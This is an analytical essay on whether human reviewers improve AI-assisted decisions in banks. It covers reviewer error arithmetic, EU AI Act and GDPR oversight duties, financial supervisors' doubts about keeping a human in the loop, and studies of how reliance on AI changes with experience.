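### Giving the AI too little weight

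Losses of this kind could come from following the AI when it is wrong or from ignoring it when it is right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separate the two more carefully than most. They also summarise a 2023 experiment that Agarwal and Moehring ran with other colleagues, in which professional radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. They describe the radiologists' final judgement with an equation in log odds, where the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

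log odds (final) = 0.26 × log odds (AI) + 0.87 × log odds (own reading)

If the AI and the radiologist have independent evidence, and the prior chance of disease is 50%, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist's own reading leaves her at 50% and the AI says 90%. She should end at 90%, but a weight of 0.26 on the AI's prediction takes her only to 64%. This is consistent with Dratsch's results, because a radiologist can give AI too little weight on average and still make some bad mistakes by following it.

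In a 2024 fact-checking experiment of their own, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false, and showed them the probability of truth that OpenAI's GPT-4o had assigned. People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but which did better depended on the AI's confidence. People would have done better to follow the AI when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. When it put the probability at 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time.

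Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely uncertain, as people who worry about complacency would expect. This reduced their accuracy only slightly. Overconfidence in their own judgement was a larger problem, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. In a second round, accuracy was 72.3% when people made every decision with the AI's help, and 74.9% when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest.

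An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates the effect of human review with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Working alone with web access, the model was right 86.4% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues predict 83.0% accuracy if people made every decision with its help, and 86.7% if they judged only the 13.9% of statements where they could still be expected to beat it. Human review of every decision therefore made little difference to accuracy with the 2024 model, but would lower it by more than three percentage points with the 2026 one. These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they assume that people would respond the same way to the same probability from a better model.

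### When a reviewer improves on the model

The claim that most overrides are mistakes can be true of one model and false of another, even if the reviewer stays the same. With e for the AI's error rate, c for the reviewer's catch rate and f for her needless override rate, the earlier condition for review to beat the AI alone becomes

ec > (1 − e)f

For yes-or-no decisions, this means that more than half of her overrides have to be right. Take a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct recommendations, which would be an impressive record. Over 10,000 cases she does this:

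| AI error rate | Errors repaired | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | +0.6 points | 62% |
| 0.5% | 40 of 50 | about 100 of 9,950 | −0.6 points | 29% |

Her skill is the same in both rows. With the better model, she has fewer errors to find and slightly more correct answers to spoil. Her overrides do more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below f / (c + f), or about 1.2%.

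The same calculation shows how a warning about over-trust could backfire. Suppose the model errs in 2% of 10,000 cases, and after a training course the reviewer catches 90% of the errors but also wrongly changes 2% of the correct recommendations. She now corrects 180 errors and introduces 196, so the firm's decisions get worse even though its catch rate improves. This isn't inevitable, since Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones when they had money at stake and immediate feedback. But a general instruction to be sceptical doesn't help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones.

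If a missed error costs the firm k times as much as a needless override, review reduces the total cost of mistakes when

k > (1 − e)f / (ec)

With the model that errs 0.5% of the time, k has to be more than about 2.5. That is a low threshold for an analyst whose needless override takes up half an hour of a colleague's time and whose missed error lets a money launderer through. The reviewer's salary raises the threshold somewhat. It also rises if she checks less as the model improves. If her catch rate fell to 40% and nothing else changed, k would have to be about 5.

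### What has to be true of the work

A firm needs outcome data to show that a model is better than its staff. Dawes was clear that researchers can't fit a formula to an outcome nobody can measure. A bank can see which borrowers default, but it usually can't see which cleared alerts involved money laundering. If it trains a model on which alerts analysts escalated, the model learns to predict the analysts' decisions. It may apply their judgement more consistently than they can, but it will also repeat any mistake they all make.

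Even outcomes that seem reliable can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. A firm that scored overrides against such answers would sometimes penalise the right decision.

Conditions also have to stay fairly stable. Dietvorst and colleagues built their airline model from data for 2006 to 2010 and tested it on 2011, when the busiest states were presumably much the same. A credit model that learned from years of low interest rates may do badly when rates jump, and its past accuracy won't show this. People may do badly too, so losing the evidence that the model is better doesn't show that the reviewer is better.

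The remaining condition is that the reviewer has no useful information that the model lacks. Dawes said he could find no study in which experts beat statistical prediction "when both are based on the same codable input variables". A loan officer who has phoned the owner and learned that the lawsuit is over has information that the model lacks. Meehl recognised such cases. In his famous example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should overrule the formula.

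Defenders of the formula reply that people are too quick to see exceptions. An officer can easily persuade herself, for example, that a charming applicant is one. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota say that formulas outperform experts even when the expert has also interviewed the person, and that experts who are allowed to overrule the formula in exceptional cases do worse.

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) gave 150 loan specialists simplified versions of real applications, designed to contain nothing useful beyond the AI's risk score. Specialists who saw only whether the score was above or below 50% were four percentage points more accurate in their decisions than those who saw the exact score, and six points more accurate than those with no AI. Seeing less helped because it left them less room to misjudge the score. But the specialists couldn't phone applicants,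 so the experiment can't show how often a real loan officer has useful information to add.

Rare and costly cases can fail all of these conditions at once. Few past examples exist, the outcome may stay hidden, and the useful evidence may be a customer's remark to a cashier. A low overall error rate can hide this problem. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases involve a new kind of fraud scheme, and the AI gets 30 of them wrong but makes only 20 mistakes on the other 9,900. Its overall error rate is still 0.5%. If the reviewer with the 80% catch rate looks only at the 100 unusual cases, she corrects 24 errors and overturns about one correct recommendation. On the other 9,900, she corrects 16 errors and overturns about 99 correct recommendations.

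So the same person can improve decisions on a small part of the work and make them worse on the rest. That part is hard to identify in advance. Sending people the cases where the AI was unsure worked for Agarwal's fact-checkers, whose AI gave probabilities that matched how often statements were true. The same approach could miss a new kind of fraud, because an AI that has never seen it may be confident that nothing is wrong.

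## The view that responsibility must rest with the firm, not the reviewer

If an AI classifies a new kind of fraud as legitimate with high confidence, the case may never reach an analyst. People at the bank decide which cases analysts see, how many alerts each analyst has to clear, and how much of a case appears on the screen. On the third view, these decisions do more to let errors through than anything the reviewer does, so the people who make them should be responsible for the results.

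An analyst who gets 20 alerts a day and spends half an hour checking the transactions behind each one needs ten hours. If he has eight, at least four of the 20 alerts he signs off each day will go through on little more than the AI's summary, however well trained or conscientious he is.

### Why lawmakers want a human reviewer

The clearest argument for requiring a reviewer is that customers can then challenge a decision in front of somebody with the power to change it, which lawyers call contestability. For example, a woman whose bank has refused her a loan can ask the officer why, and tell him that the model has counted a debt she repaid last year.

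A reviewer also gives a regulator someone to question. The officer can explain what he knew and why he accepted the model's recommendation, and the bank can discipline him if he was careless. A person may also notice a mistake that nobody thought to test for. If a software update makes the model treat monthly incomes as annual ones, it will consistently refuse good customers. An officer who sees it turn down a surgeon for earning too little should realise that something is wrong.

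For a decision to be contestable, someone must be able to reopen it afterwards, but a person need not have approved it in advance. A colleague who has never seen the file may review it better than the officer who agreed with the model. But customers appeal only against decisions that hurt them. A money launderer won't complain that the bank has cleared his account, so the bank has to check for that kind of error itself.

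### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law on human oversight of what the Act calls high-risk AI systems. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

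The deployer, here the bank that uses the system, has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

The Act counts only some financial uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It exempts fraud detection from the credit category and doesn't list banks' anti-money-laundering monitoring. Article 14 would therefore not normally cover the analyst's alerts or a loan officer's decision about a company.

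The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

A provider can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk because it only supports a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people may over-rely on a system meant only as support, and that no authority reviews the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale. The exception isn't open to systems that profile individuals, so the gap is narrower for credit scoring.

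Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives individuals a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A bank may still automate such a decision if, for example, it needs to do so to enter into a contract or the customer has explicitly consented. The customer can then ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

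A bank can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having somebody click "approve". European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice set a demanding test in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain it, the test is whether the score was decisive for the lender's final decision, even if a person at the lender had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a bank could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

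A careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate score, so her record will look much like that of a colleague who lets the score decide. Reasons she wrote at the time, or a note of a phone call to the applicant, would help to distinguish her from that colleague. Even so, Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made the decision.

### Why awareness may not be enough

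Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the article as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the user manual. That paragraph would not reduce the number of alerts an analyst has to clear. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which is another reason to doubt that a notice would help.

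Laux and Ruschemeier also think the explicit duty concerning automation bias doesn't match the causes of the problem, because only the software provider has it. Research links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to account for their decisions, as well as to the design of the screen. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank controls most of the rest.

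They argue that the bank's duty to provide competent and well-supported staff should also cover automation bias. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they expect both the bank and the provider to take measures that actually reduce the bias. This is a plausible reading of the Act, but it is their own, and a provider could argue for a narrower one.

Even on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. If a loan officer approves one bad loan on the AI's recommendation, that doesn't show she over-relied on the AI, because evidence of a bias usually has to come from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine her working conditions and check timestamps for signs that she wasn't paying attention.

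People sometimes can't agree on what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, where a provider says its system should select every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so it fails the provider's test. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't require her to use the provider's threshold. It would then be hard to show that she had over-relied on the AI.

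A duty that addresses only over-reliance could also encourage too many overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider might protect itself by displaying doubts about the system's output, and the needless overrides that followed would harm the bank and its customers. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion.

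### Who takes the blame

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and compares them with research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial tool.

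Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and both would then go through democratic review. A bank has no democratic review, but before a credit model goes live it could plant errors and measure how many its officers catch. If they caught 30%, the bank would have to decide whether it still wanted the model, knowing that 70% of the model's errors would probably reach customers.

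Some of the evidence is more favourable to reviewers than Green is. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study seem to have caught about half of the better AI's errors, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people on average did better with AI than without it. But a bank whose reviewers catch only half the errors needs other safeguards, and it may not look for them if it tells its board that a person checks every decision.

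When an error gets through, the anthropologist M. C. Elish thinks the blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, even if that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, but many accounts still blame the operators for the accident.

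Her cases come from outside finance, so they can't show how often this happens in banks. But a bank's files would make it easy to blame the reviewer. The reviewer in the previous section caught 80% of a model's errors when it was wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, but she still signed 40 wrong recommendations. An investigator who opens one of those files will see a warning sign that now looks obvious and the name of the person who missed it, and probably won't consider the 160 errors she corrected.

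### Supervisors question the human in the loop

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record doubts about human review at a February meeting of an advisory group that includes bankers, technology companies and academics. Members said that keeping a human in the loop might become increasingly strained as firms adopt AI agents. One thought errors could become hard to detect, so firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time rather than its outputs. These were the members' own views, not policy, and some members work for companies that would benefit from lighter requirements.

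By May, officials were expressing similar doubts. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop.

In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in June as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) stressed how quickly AI was improving. In 2019 the length of the software tasks that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and by 2024 it was doubling about every four. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person oversee everything an agent does. Her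 remark was about software that acts by itself, so it doesn't apply directly to an officer who approves ten loans a day, and a speech doesn't change anyone's legal duties.

The FSB's guidance is more detailed, although it isn't legally binding either. In a June draft, the FSB listed the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" as a common misconception. It said reviewers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and that firms should assess whether their oversight works. It also suggested investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations.

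The FSB treats human approval of every decision as one option among several. This approval might suit health insurance claims, where accuracy can matter more than speed. Elsewhere, a person might step in only when the AI has low confidence, or set the limits within which it works.

One of the draft's case studies describes a large bank whose AI agent proposes rules for detecting fraud. The bank processes millions of payments a day, and its analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. According to the FSB, it helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% from the same half of the previous year, though other changes could have contributed too. Reviewing rules uses the analysts' time well, because one decision affects a great many payments. For the same reason, a bad rule they miss could do far more damage than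 one bad decision about a payment.

The draft is less convincing about systems that are hard to explain. The FSB lists increased human oversight among the ways to compensate for limited explainability, but this relies most on reviewers when they have the least information for checking the system's output.

The final guidance, in October, moved towards more human involvement. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Supervisors therefore still want human review, but they expect firms to decide where they need it.

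Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reaffirmed in June 2026 that it did not intend to introduce rules specifically for AI, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. In July it published a review by Sheldon Mills of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, Mills found the existing rules broadly sound but expected them to come under strain as AI gains autonomy. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026).

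Binding British rules already hold people above the reviewer accountable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager is responsible for a defined part of the firm, and regulators can penalise one who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that part. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay as it is, with some clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

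American guidance also concentrates on the model. In 2011, regulators asked banks to have informed, independent people challenge each model's assumptions and limits. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 with a text that is explicitly non-binding and excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises alerts.

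### Firms still depend on people

A firm that is responsible for its AI must still give somebody the job of reading loan files and spotting strange payments, and that person could be the next to take the blame. The Senior Managers Regime at least places responsibility on people who can hire staff, shorten queues or withdraw a model.

In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620. He had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised a supplier properly during an IT migration. After the migration, many customers couldn't get into their accounts. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that regulators can hold an individual executive responsible for a supplier's technology.

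A bank that rents its AI may be in the same position as the critics' loan officer, with responsibility but not much control. Members of the Bank of England's advisory group said that suppliers can change their systems at short notice, and that firms often can't see much of how a model is designed. If many banks rent the same model, one fault could affect all of them while each bank sees only its own cases. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the review concluded supervision can't remain firm-by-firm, because shared dependence on AI creates risks across the whole system.

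Moving responsibility to the firm doesn't guarantee that the firm will want to check, either. A bank, like the analyst, may never learn that it cleared a money launderer, and an error that nobody discovers costs it nothing. Its incentive to check depends largely on supervisors looking for such errors. The European Banking Authority has linked serious anti-money-laundering failures to firms' misuse of compliance software (covered in a later section).

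A firm that removes its reviewers may also lose the people who could tell when the model has gone wrong. Officers who phone applicants find out that a lawsuit has ended, or that a whole trade has started to struggle, and the bank can use what they learn to correct the model. If nobody has read an application for three years, the executive who answers for the model will have nobody to ask whether the reports about it make sense. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament raised a related worry that when AI takes on more than the supporting role its designers intended, people miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

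This is a good reason to keep people doing the work, but they don't have to sign every decision. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month and has 100 hours of officers' time. It could give every application six minutes. Or it could pick 200 at random, have officers spend half an hour deciding each before they see the AI's answer, and let the model decide the other 800. The second arrangement would keep the officers in practice and show the bank where their judgement differs from the model's. But the other 800 applications would have no reviewer, and under Article 22 the individuals among those applicants would need a way to ask for one.

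## Does reliance grow with experience?

Most reviewers see the AI's answer first on every case, throughout their time in the job. If the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model is right, we would expect them to check a little less each month. An officer who decides 200 applications before she sees the AI's answers, by contrast, has to form her own view of each one.

To test whether reliance grows with experience, researchers would have to measure whether professionals accept more of a system's errors after months of use than at the start. They would need to follow the same people throughout, because those who dislike a system may stop using it and drop out of the data. The system would have to stay much the same, because it makes sense to follow an improved one more often. Researchers would also have to know which recommendations were wrong.

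Hardly any research meets these conditions. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they can't show whether an effect persists. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use, according to the reviews cited in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026).

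### Three changes that look alike

An analyst who agrees with his AI more often after a year than in his first month may have learned that the system is good, may be checking less, or may have lost the ability to check. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 recommendations, 950 right and 50 wrong.

| | Agrees with the AI | Errors caught | Right answers changed | Errors caught if given plenty of time |
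|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 87.5% | 30 | 95 | 40 |
| A year later, has learned the AI is good | 96% | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A year later, checks less | 96% | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| A year later, can no longer check | 96% | 10 | 30 | 10 |

An analyst may come to rely more on AI with experience in three ways. He may learn that the AI is good and no longer change its correct answers to wrong ones, while still catching, say, 60% of its errors. His manager should be pleased with that change. He may also check less, so that his catch rate falls to, say, 20%, but it would recover if he had the time and a reason to look. Or he may lose the ability to tell a good summary from a bad one, in which case more time won't help. The same person may change in all three ways at once.

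### Trust over weeks and years

In the few experiments that last longer than one sitting, first impressions strongly affect trust, which changes slowly. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, asked 201 people to search for housing in three sessions within a week. In each task, only one of 12 homes met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent. Participants could look through the homes themselves or ask an AI system for a suggestion, and they earned 25p for finding the right one. The accuracy of the advice varied by group and session, and participants filled in a questionnaire about trust after each session. People who got bad advice in the first session could still come to trust the system if its later advice was consistently accurate.

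Kahr (2025) also found in her doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so that they rely on a system too much or too little for a while. In one experiment, people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks, while the AI's performance changed. Across the thesis, she concludes that people became more tolerant of a system's errors as they grew familiar with it.

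Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing that people accept more errors as they gain experience. But tolerating an error can be sensible. A loan officer who has seen a model get 300 applications right shouldn't abandon it because it misread one lawsuit, though she should still correct the mistake. Kahr notes that it may not always be appropriate for trust to recover after errors.

Trust and reliance followed different paths over time in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023). Participants estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of high or low accuracy. Those with the accurate AI said they trusted it more as the cases went on. Reliance didn't decline, but it didn't clearly increase either.

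Attitudes outside the laboratory also seem to become more selective. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which people came to see AI as more reliable. They used it where they thought it was reliable and legitimate, and were more cautious where they saw risks to their data. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show whether anyone missed more errors.

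In this research, the professionals with the longest experience of an AI tool work in logistics. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts could point out the system's flaws but had come to trust it anyway. Frequent attempts to improve it disrupted that trust, because the experts found it harder to understand and control. Although they trusted the system, they still overrode plans they knew to be correct to protect their colleagues' well-being. The interviews rely on the experts' memories of how their trust developed, and nobody measured whether the number of errors they caught changed over time.

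*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) covers a narrower question with far more data, using 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots on the chess website Lichess over more than five years. The study included at most each person's first 50 games. After a game, a player can ask a chess program to grade every move and show better ones. Players did this for 15% of games, and how often a given player asked barely changed as they played more games.

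The program is much stronger than any human player and gives its advice only after the game is over, so players had no realistic chance of accepting a serious error. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about over-reliance, but it does show that regular use of a trusted AI doesn't necessarily lead people to consult it more.

Riedl and Bogert's study also shows that comparing heavy users with light ones can be misleading. Players who asked for more feedback seemed to improve more, but the benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation, because keen players both asked for feedback and got better. Similarly, the people who have used an AI tool most may have differed from everyone else before they started.

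### Software users approve less and interrupt more

Software provides the largest record of how people supervise AI as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing and running code. The agent asks for approval before each action by default, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

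The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, and that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

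That is a reasonable interpretation, but an interruption isn't always a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If 10 turns in 100 go wrong, a user who interrupts nine of the 100 may have stopped anywhere from zero to nine errors. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, but this is a problem only if those turns contain mistakes.

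The rise in automatic approval is just as hard to interpret, because people can click "approve" without checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention. They lose very little oversight by switching to automatic approval. Manual approval is also the default setting, so some new users may have just taken a while to change it.

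The figures don't track the same people using the same system over time. Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day since signing up. Such heavy users are unusual, and they probably used later versions of the agent than people who stopped using it in October. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

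A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests that people who delegate more may also know more. It analyses about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude itself rated how expert the user seemed at the task. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert to about 12. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or above. But expertise at a task isn't the same as long use of a tool. The ratings also depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent, so users who checked its work well were more likely to count as experts.

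Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but checking a loan recommendation may take a phone call and half an hour with the accounts. Anthropic suggests that this difficulty could slow the growth of trust in fields such as finance. It could also have the opposite effect, because people may check less from the start, find fewer errors and have less reason to lose trust.

### Judges who went back to old habits

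Kentucky judges came to rely less on algorithmic advice over time. In 2011 the state made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which used data on more than a million criminal cases, found that judges significantly changed how they set bail but released only slightly more defendants. These changes then faded as judges returned to their previous habits.

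Virginia introduced risk scores in the early 2000s for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies or sex offences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just above or below a cut-off. Those just below it, for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison, were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, but judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who received it and appeared to use the scores less over time.

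Judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a similar sentencing tool from the start, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023). Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about the tool, which the state introduced in 2020. The judges interviewed may not be typical, since only 15 of the 86 she approached took part.

The Kentucky and Virginia studies are strong evidence that professionals don't inevitably defer more to a system the longer they have it. They cover real decisions with serious consequences, and they follow courts for far longer than any of the experiments. But they measure how much the scores influenced judges, not how many wrong scores the judges caught. A judge who ignores a score isn't checking it for errors, and she may be making the same mistakes she made before the score existed, as people who worry about needless overrides would expect.

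The judges may also have had good reason to lose interest. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that Virginia's scores reduced reoffending. Even under ideal conditions, the scores could explain less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. If a tool adds little to what judges already know, using it less is a form of learning. Claude Code improved while Anthropic was collecting its data, so its users may also have been learning when they came to rely on it more.

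### What could explain the difference

Whether reliance grows with experience probably depends partly on how useful the advice is, but five features of the work could also matter. The evidence for each is indirect, because none of these studies varied them over months and measured how reliance changed.

**How often users see the system fail** is the explanation with the best experimental support. Tolmeijer and Kahr both found that accuracy affects trust, and Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes. These experiments lasted two weeks at most. A judge may hear about a defendant who committed a crime after she released him, but she can't find out whether a defendant she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. The failures she sees therefore mostly come from leniency. After Kentucky's law took effect, missed court dates and crimes by released defendants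 both increased. These increases may have led judges to return to their old habits, though this is conjecture.

There is good evidence from real decisions that professionals' reliance on advice depends partly on **whether it fits existing practice**. Virginia's scores rated young defendants as high risk, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It rose by four points. The logistics experts similarly rejected correct plans that would have been hard on their colleagues. It is less clear that such conflicts make professionals resist advice more each year.

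A bank's AI may cause fewer conflicts of this kind if it was trained on analysts' past decisions, because the analysts will have little reason to disagree with its recommendations.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that workload affects complacency in laboratory experiments, but nobody has shown that it makes reliance grow over the years. It could plausibly do so where following the AI saves time. In Anthropic's data on its business customers' agents, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic thinks one likely reason for the lower figure is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. De Jong notes that productivity targets leave professionals little room to reflect on AI advice.

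A risk score saves a judge much less work, because she still has to hear the case. Pennsylvania's tool could even create work, since its only recommendation was to seek more information on certain defendants. That usually meant a new report from an already busy probation department.

Judges say they care about who takes the blame. Many told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. Virginia designed its scores for sex offenders so that they could only lengthen recommended sentences, yet sentences for this group fell after the state introduced the scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover to be lenient.

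An analyst who clears an alert on the AI's advice may feel similarly protected, while one who wrongly overrides it bears the blame alone. This could make reliance more attractive, particularly at a firm that punishes mistaken overrides. It doesn't explain why judges used the scores less over time, unless they gradually learned that following the scores gave them little protection.

The easiest feature for a firm to change is whether people must justify departing from a recommendation. Virginia's scores influenced sentences, but Stevenson and Doleac argue that such scores are unlikely to bring about reform effectively unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. They studied a system without such a penalty and didn't compare it with one that penalized departures. Kentucky's experience shows that legally requiring judges to consider a score doesn't ensure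 that they keep following it.

Many firms could easily make it harder to override an AI recommendation than to accept it, without meaning to. If an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to override it, every override takes time and leaves a record that someone may question. She may then follow the AI more often even if she trusts it no more than before. Requiring reasons for both choices would remove that difference, but it would also slow down the many cases where the AI is right.

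### No long-run evidence from banks

No published study appears to have measured whether loan officers or compliance analysts accept more of an AI's errors after months of use. The research on repeated use that de Jong describes covers legal decisions, chess and logistics, but not banking.

Reliance could grow with experience in compliance work, because analysts face long queues, seldom learn which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and usually receive advice that resembles their own past decisions. The case is less clear for loan officers, who eventually hear about some of their bad loans and can discover a mistake in the model's data the same day by calling an applicant. Checking should therefore decline faster among analysts than among loan officers, but this prediction is extrapolated from other kinds of work.

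A bank could test whether its own analysts rely more on AI as they gain experience. It would plant errors in the AI recommendations that new analysts review in their first month, plant errors of similar difficulty a year later, and record any changes to the AI in between. If the analysts caught a smaller share of the errors the second time, the bank could give them another set with plenty of time, to see whether they had stopped looking or could no longer find the errors. It would also have to account for analysts who left during the year, since the ones who stayed may be those who liked the AI from the start.

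## Why a decline in checking is hard to notice

If a bank's reviewers start checking less, probably neither they nor the bank will notice unless the bank has planted errors in their work. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 AI recommendations a month, and 2% of them are wrong. If her catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, she lets through 12 errors a month instead of four. At about 50 recommendations a day, that is one extra error every two or three days, among more than a hundred correct recommendations.

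She can't learn from the extra eight files, because she hears about such mistakes late or not at all. Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that her own confidence is a poor guide too. The records look the same to her manager whether or not she has checked carefully.

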